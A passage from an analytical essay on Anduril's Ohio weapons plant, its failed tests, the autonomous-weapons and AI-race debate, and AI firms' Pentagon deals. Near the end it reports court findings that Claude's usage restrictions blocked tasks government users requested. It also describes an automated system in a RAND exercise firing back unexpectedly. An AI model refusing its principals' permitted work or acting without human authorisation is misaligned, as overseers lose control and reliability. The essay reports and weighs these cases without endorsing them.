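In 2024 Brose promised that Arsenal-1 would employ more than 1,500 people, take an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, and produce "tens of thousands" of vehicles and weapons a year. The start has gone well by industry standards. Production of Fury began in March 2026, ahead of the July target, and Plant Services reports that the first Ohio-built aircraft left the line on 27 July, 557 days after Anduril announced the project. In March the company planned to have about 250 workers there by the end of the year (Reuters, *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days*, 2026). By October it had more than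 300 (J News Network, *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees*, 2026).

Anduril's output is far below what it promised. The Fury line could make 150 aircraft a year if it ran three shifts a day, but Anduril would not tell reporters its actual rate. When the first aircraft appeared in July, the main hangar was unfinished and the second building was only a shell, according to WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026). Even 150 a year is at most 1.5 percent of "tens of thousands". Nearly all the rest would have to be smaller products, such as the Barracuda cruise missile and the Roadrunner interceptor, whose production lines Anduril planned to open by the end of 2026.

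The project has also grown, and Anduril, which had spent about $1 billion by March, now plans some 4,000 jobs by 2035. It shares the risk with JobsOhio, the state's development corporation, which gave it a $310 million grant, as Shillcock reported in *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026).

Orders may soon limit Fury production more than factory capacity does. The Air Force chose Fury for production in June 2026. It wants 500 aircraft of this class in service by 2032, out of a planned 1,000, according to AirPro News' *US Air Force Names FQ-42A Vengeance and FQ-44A Fury CCAs* (2026). That is roughly 80 a year, and General Atomics is building a competing aircraft for the same program. Anduril's line alone could make more than the Air Force plans to buy from both companies combined. Fury is also still unproven. It has flown beside F-35 fighters,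 but Newdick wrote in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (2026) that it had not yet really demonstrated teamwork with a crewed jet.

In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to buy roughly 10,000 lower-cost missiles over three years from Anduril and three other companies (Washington Technology, *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round*, 2026). This is the best sign that it accepts the argument for producing weapons in large numbers. If the companies deliver, they will make about six times as many missiles a year as the JASSM-ER line in Anduril's comparison. Investors already expect growth on that scale. An employee share sale in October valued Anduril at $90 billion (Dina, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, 2026), about 40 times its 2025 revenue.

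In Anduril's 2024 plan, "Arsenal-2" was the name for a future copy of its Ohio plant, possibly in an allied country. The Arsenal-2 that President Trump announced in October 2026 is instead a shipyard that will make components for Virginia-class nuclear submarines, with $3.7 billion from Anduril, according to Seapower Magazine's *Anduril, U.S. Navy Invest $6.6B to Expand America’s Submarine Industrial Base* (2026). Nuclear submarines are among the most exquisite weapons. Anduril never ruled such weapons out, but it is now helping to scale up production of a kind it said could not be scaled quickly.

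### Failed tests

In November 2025, The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reported that two of Anduril's Altius drones had crashed in Air Force tests that month. In August, a mechanical fault had damaged the engine of the company's uncrewed fighter before a planned flight, and an interceptor had crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. In May, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice had stopped because they were not following their instructions.

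Schimpf blamed competitors. "This is what happens when you disrupt an industry," he said in an interview in Albergotti's *Anduril CEO* (2025), adding that the older companies would "fight dirty". He offered no evidence that they had planted the stories. The company gave a better reply in writing. Martin Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes its admission that "we do fail … a lot" and its explanation that it runs thousands of tests a year and fixes the problems it finds. Anduril said that in one case engineers halted a demonstration over a software fault, and an Altius flew two days later.

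This is a fair defense of most of the incidents, since a company that tests often will have frequent crashes. The boats are more worrying because a fault in shared software can stop many machines at once, while a dozen boats with separate crews would be very unlikely to fail together.

Anduril also conceded that Altius and its Ghost reconnaissance drone had struggled early in the war in Ukraine, where Russian jamming cut the hit rates of many drones to 10 or 15 percent. At a 10 percent hit rate, a $100,000 attack drone would cost $1 million per hit, not far below the price of a JASSM-ER. Anduril says it redesigned Ghost with Ukrainian advice and that the new version has passed American jamming tests.

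Some officials doubted the company as a whole. Albergotti repeats a report that Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, wondered aloud in 2025 whether Anduril was a real company or only made "toys". The Pentagon's orders in 2026 suggest that such doubts did not prevail.

### Ukraine, Iran and the Pacific

Jonathan Panter, a former Navy officer, doubts in *A Skeptic's View of the Hype Machine and Business Model* (2025) that the lessons of Ukraine apply to China. He points out that Ukraine launched its drone boats from its own shore, over short distances, against a badly run Russian fleet. In the Pacific, large crewed ships would have to carry such boats to the fight.

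Brose had partly anticipated this. He told Congress that the small drones used in Ukraine would not be enough and that the Pacific needed larger autonomous weapons with more range, payload and ability to survive. But those qualities make weapons expensive. The central question is how much cheaper an autonomous weapon can be once it has them, and Brose gave no price for Fury in his testimony.

Ukraine does show that numbers matter. It sent a million drones to the front in 2024, 96 percent of them made in Ukraine, according to government figures cited by DroneXL (2025). Anduril had sent about 100 Altius drones the year before. The successful mass producers were local companies close to the fighting, and Hartung notes that Ukrainians often preferred Chinese drones to American ones, which were expensive and unreliable. Hartung and Brenes write that Ukraine has also depended on artillery, armored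 vehicles and guided missiles, and that drones have not broken the stalemate.

The popularity of Chinese drones exposes a tension in Anduril's premises. If China already makes more drones than the United States, it is well placed to win a contest to build simple machines from commercial parts. Albergotti observes that the supply chains for making many things entirely in the United States don't yet exist. Brose responds by counting the output of all the allies together. Anduril could also reply that Taiwan's defenders need only enough weapons to stop an invasion fleet at sea, so they don't have to match China's total production.

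The fighting with Iran provides evidence for both sides. Panter notes that the American strikes of 2025 needed stealth bombers, submarine-launched cruise missiles and advanced fighters to deal with air defenses. In March 2026, Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* reported that that year's war was "burning through U.S. munitions". Anduril says the operations support its case for production capacity, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril raises $5 billion in Series H funding round*. They do support the premise about stockpiles, even though Iran is a much weaker opponent than China, but they don't show that cheaper autonomous weapons could have done the work of the bombers.

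Panter's other objection is commercial. He argues that once the military has filled its warehouses with cheap weapons, it will stop buying until a major war uses them up, and no sensible company would bet on such a war. He suspects that the new companies will sell hardware for little profit and earn their money by licensing and updating the software that connects it, which would make the weapons expensive over time. Anduril's wish to keep the rights to its code fits this suspicion, but its spending on factories fits less well, because a company that expected little profit from hardware would probably not put billions of dollars into making it. The war in Iran also suggests that smaller conflicts can create a steady demand for replacements.

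### Whether confidence makes war more likely

Hartung discusses the 2022 manifesto by name and accepts much of Brose's criticism of the Pentagon, though he mistakenly places Brose at Palantir. He agrees that a few big firms grow rich on aircraft carriers and tanks that are increasingly easy to destroy. But he objects that faith in new technology will persuade American leaders that they can "beat" a nuclear-armed China, which would make them more willing to fight.

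He and Brenes support this with a history of "miracle weapons". In Vietnam, the United States built an electronic network to find enemy fighters, who fooled it with decoys such as fake bridges. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that laser-guided weapons had needed one bomb per target. But government auditors found that destroying a target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones.

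These cases show that new weapons often disappoint, but they are weaker evidence that confidence in weapons starts wars. They also count more against Anduril's 2022 faith in superior technology than against its later argument, because someone who plans for a 300-day war with enormous losses is not promising an easy victory. Still, uncrewed weapons would let a president fight with fewer American deaths, which could make the decision to fight easier. And if China were losing such a war, it would still have its nuclear weapons, which Brose never mentions in his testimony.

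## Autonomous weapons, the AI race and the response from AI safety

In his 2022 essay, Stephens says very little about who controls an autonomous weapon, what happens when it makes a mistake, or how it might escalate a war. That omission is reasonable in an essay about purchasing rules, but Anduril predicted in its full document that battlefields would be full of intelligent machines, and the company now wants to build tens of thousands of them.

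### Who chooses the target

A person flies a remotely piloted drone into its target while watching through its camera. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that most drones in Ukraine still worked this way in October 2025.

Other systems use AI to advise a person who makes the decision. The best-known is Project Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, which Palantir now runs. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* describes a March 2026 demonstration in which an officer clicked on a row of white trucks in a satellite feed. Within seconds the software suggested a weapon, worked out the fuel and ammunition, and drew up a strike plan. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described the human part as "left click, right click, left click".

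The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of AI, reports in *AI Safety Newsletter #70* that Maven lets 20 people do targeting work that once took 2,000. If the number of targets stays the same, people spend a hundredth as much time on each. Much of the time saved had probably been spent searching through images, not deciding whether to strike. But Maven helped generate thousands of targets in the first weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, and at that pace a person may do little more than agree with the software.

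Autonomous weapons choose their own targets once activated. Scharre points out that navies have had them since the 1980s, as ship defenses that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Crews have seldom used the automatic mode in combat. Patriot air defense batteries, which have a similar mode, hit friendly forces in 2003.

Anduril's Fury could belong in either of the last two groups. Brose told the columnist Ross Douthat in the New York Times interview *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century* (2026) that the jet takes off and maneuvers without human control and fires weapons "under the supervision of human beings". Whether Fury is an autonomous weapon depends on who chooses the targets, not on whether it flies itself. A person chooses them if a pilot in a nearby fighter approves each shot, but Fury does if the pilot only sends it into an area and can call it back. "Supervision"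 could mean either arrangement, and a software update might be enough to switch the aircraft from one to the other.

### What American policy allows

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but some systems are exempt, such as those that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. The word "appropriate" is broad enough that a commander who activates a weapon in a particular area for a particular time may have exercised enough judgment without approving each target.

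American officers often say they want a human "in the loop", but Scharre notes that this is not official policy. Brose reads the policy the same way. "It doesn't say you're not allowed to automate the kill chain," he told Douthat in May 2026. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

Most of the pressure in 2026 has been for faster adoption. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the armed services to "accelerate like hell" on AI, and in June President Trump ordered them to speed up again, as Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). By December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

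Congress has shown some interest in limits. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported in July (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), though the panel's approval does not make them law. Such rules will need clear definitions, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

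### Brose and Luckey on the ethics

Brose thinks existing law, policy and military doctrine can govern autonomous weapons as they governed earlier weapons. He finds both usual positions on the technology too simple. One side says that America must take people out of the decision because its enemies will, and the other wants an outright ban. He also expects the armed forces, which he calls inherently conservative, to test a machine thoroughly before they trust it.

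He would accept much more autonomy in defense than in attack, because people may react too slowly to defend themselves against missiles. He would require machines that search for targets to meet "a far higher bar". He would also let machines do more inside a declared war zone, after the United States has warned fishing boats and airliners to stay away. That works best at sea, where much of an invasion fleet would be, because a warning cannot clear 23 million people out of Taiwan.

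Douthat asked whether Brose ever feared where the technology could lead. Brose said it would be irresponsible not to, but added that what people will condone depends on their circumstances. He pointed out that few would have supported an atomic bomb a few years before the Second World War. This candid answer weakens his case for relying on existing rules. If people relax those rules in a desperate war, the rules will offer less protection at the time when armies are using autonomous weapons most.

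Brose and Luckey agree that elected governments, not companies, should set the limits. Brose says that a weapons maker cannot sell to the Pentagon and then forbid it to use the weapons in Yemen or share them with Israel. He says a company that objects should "walk away", and he considers that choice ethically sound. In March 2026, according to a Fortune headline, Luckey told Silicon Valley to accept that such decisions are "in the hands of the people".

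The democratic case for this is good, because voters can remove a president but not Palmer Luckey. But it relies on rules that elected officials have so far left vague, and the companies that promise to obey those officials also spend millions of dollars lobbying them.

### The race argument

Supporters of rapid military AI development usually justify it by saying that countries are in a race. They argue that autonomous weapons react faster than people, so a military that has them will beat one that does not. They also argue that China and Russia would keep building them if the United States stopped, so American restraint would weaken the country without making anyone safer. Luckey adds that the weapons may prevent war. He told The New York Times that all three countries were building AI arms as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction".

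There is good evidence that China is building such weapons. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed drones meant to fly themselves alongside fighter jets. Three American officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon had concluded its own program was behind, and another said that Anduril's early start on Fury was partly an effort to catch up. It is much less clear who leads overall, because budgets are secret and each country judges the others partly by what they choose to show at parades.

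Scharre doubts there is an arms race in spending, because AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the American defense budget. The Pentagon's recent request for more than $13 billion for autonomous systems, out of a total of about $1 trillion, is roughly in line with that. He sees an "adoption competition", won by whoever learns to use the technology best. With the tank, working out how to use it mattered more than having it first. If he is right, careful testing is part of winning, because it is how a military finds out what works.

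The claim that restraint leaves the other side ahead is strongest when restraint means giving up a useful weapon. Scharre himself considers a total ban unrealistic. He also takes seriously a question from Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, about what America should do if its rivals' machines made worse but faster decisions. The claim is weaker against a rule that weapons must pass their tests, because a drone that attacks its own side gives no advantage.

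It does not apply to limits that both sides accept. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi pledged to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge is narrow and nonbinding, but the two countries made it despite their rivalry. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* says that the charity, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, helped fund the American-Chinese talks that came before the pledge. Outsiders can't easily judge how much those talks contributed.

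Founders Pledge also predicts a "race to the bottom" on safety. If each country skips some tests because it expects the other to do so, neither gains a lead and both end up with less reliable weapons. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who helped create Maven, similarly warns about "untested, unsafe and unproven systems". His warning carries more weight because he spent years trying to get the Pentagon to adopt AI faster.

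Neither Founders Pledge nor the Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions Anduril's manifesto, but both express concern about the kind of warfare it promotes. Founders Pledge writes that "slaughterbots" are a regular feature of the war in Ukraine, while the newsletter says that fully autonomous AI weapons are not yet in use. Founders Pledge seems to be using "slaughterbots" too loosely, since Scharre and Brose both say that people fly most of the drones in Ukraine. However, the New York Times reports that some Ukrainian drones and Russia's Lancet have gained autonomous features.

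Founders Pledge also worries that reliance on AI will make battlefield decisions catastrophically fast. Scharre compares the danger to a stock market "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another before anyone can intervene. Exchanges can halt trading, but no one has the equivalent power to pause a war. In one exercise by the RAND Corporation, a research organization that works with the military, North Korea launched a missile and an American-Japanese system fired back on its own, in a way nobody had expected. The exercise shows how such an accident could happen but not how likely it is, because the outcome depends on the designers' assumptions.

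The same problem undermines Luckey's comparison with nuclear deterrence. Deterrence works best when each side knows what the other can do. Scharre points out that a government can count an enemy's tanks and aircraft but has no good way to compare its swarming software with the enemy's without fighting. Both sides could believe they would win. Nuclear weapons also deter because using them would be a catastrophe for everyone, whereas Anduril designs many of its weapons for a military that expects to lose them in combat. Scharre does think AI could make war less likely in one way, because better surveillance makes it harder to mass troops for a surprise attack, as drones have already done at the front in Ukraine.

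Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that companies use talk of a race to lower the standards a dangerous system has to meet. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. During the Cold War, Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more than the risk of ordinary life, or about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should measure the risk and society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West conclude that an arms race does not justify letting AI companies set their own limits.

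The comparison is imperfect because Starr's figure was for power stations, not weapons. But it does show that a country can compete with a rival and still insist on safety standards. Khlaaf and West direct much of their criticism at "AI safety" organizations, which they accuse of using speculative fears of human extinction to justify looser standards for the systems militaries are adopting now. That accusation does not fit Founders Pledge well, since it wants more restraint on military AI.

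### OpenAI's partnership with Anduril

In December 2024 Anduril and OpenAI agreed to work together on defense against drones. OpenAI would train models on Anduril's data about drone threats to help American and allied forces detect and respond to attacks. The companies said the "accelerating race between the United States and China" made this "a pivotal moment", and that America could lose its technological edge if it gave ground. Until less than a year earlier, OpenAI had banned military uses of its technology.

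Some employees objected to the deal on internal forums, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* (2024), which drew on reporting by the Washington Post. They asked how OpenAI would stop anyone from using the technology against aircraft with people aboard. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, while others supported the deal. Executives replied that the work was purely defensive, that democratic governments needed the best technology, and that authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

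The employees had found a weakness in the distinction between defense and attack, which Brose also relies on. Software that can recognize and track a drone could probably learn to track a crewed aircraft, so whether it is used only for defense depends on the people using it. The companies' rationale, competition with China, was also much broader than the project. If it justifies shooting down drones, it could also justify using drones to attack.

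### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a reputation as one of the most safety-minded AI companies, but it also did military work. The AI Now Institute notes that Anthropic had a partnership with Palantir and a $200 million Pentagon contract, and Maven ran partly on a military version of Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

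In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. During those weeks Maven was using Claude to help find targets in Iran.

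Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Brose would probably agree about some AI, since he told Douthat that nobody wants an autonomous system that "hallucinates". He and Anthropic disagree about who should decide when AI is ready. Brose thinks Anthropic was wrong to try to dictate to elected leaders. But Anthropic had set its terms in a contract, which the Pentagon was free to end. By Brose's own standard, a company may decline the work, and the Pentagon did much more than find another supplier.

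OpenAI did agree to make its models available on the Pentagon's secure systems, but the terms are in dispute. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter says the contract allows autonomous kill chains, whereas OpenAI said its "red lines" were "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". Both could be partly right if the contract only requires the Pentagon to follow existing law and policy, because existing policy does not forbid autonomous weapons.

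Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned over the agreement. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", as Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reported. She complained that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its limits, but she did not object to all military work.

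The episode partly supports the race argument, because one company's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting advanced AI. But OpenAI felt it had to claim nearly the same limits in public, which suggests that Anthropic's refusal had some effect on the terms a supplier could publicly accept.

The courts have since disagreed. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

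On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The fear had some basis, since the court found that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. A weapon is also unreliable if it fails because its software blocks an order. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not to punish Anthropic for its views on regulation.

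Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. A victory might not bring back the Pentagon's business. In September the department was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).
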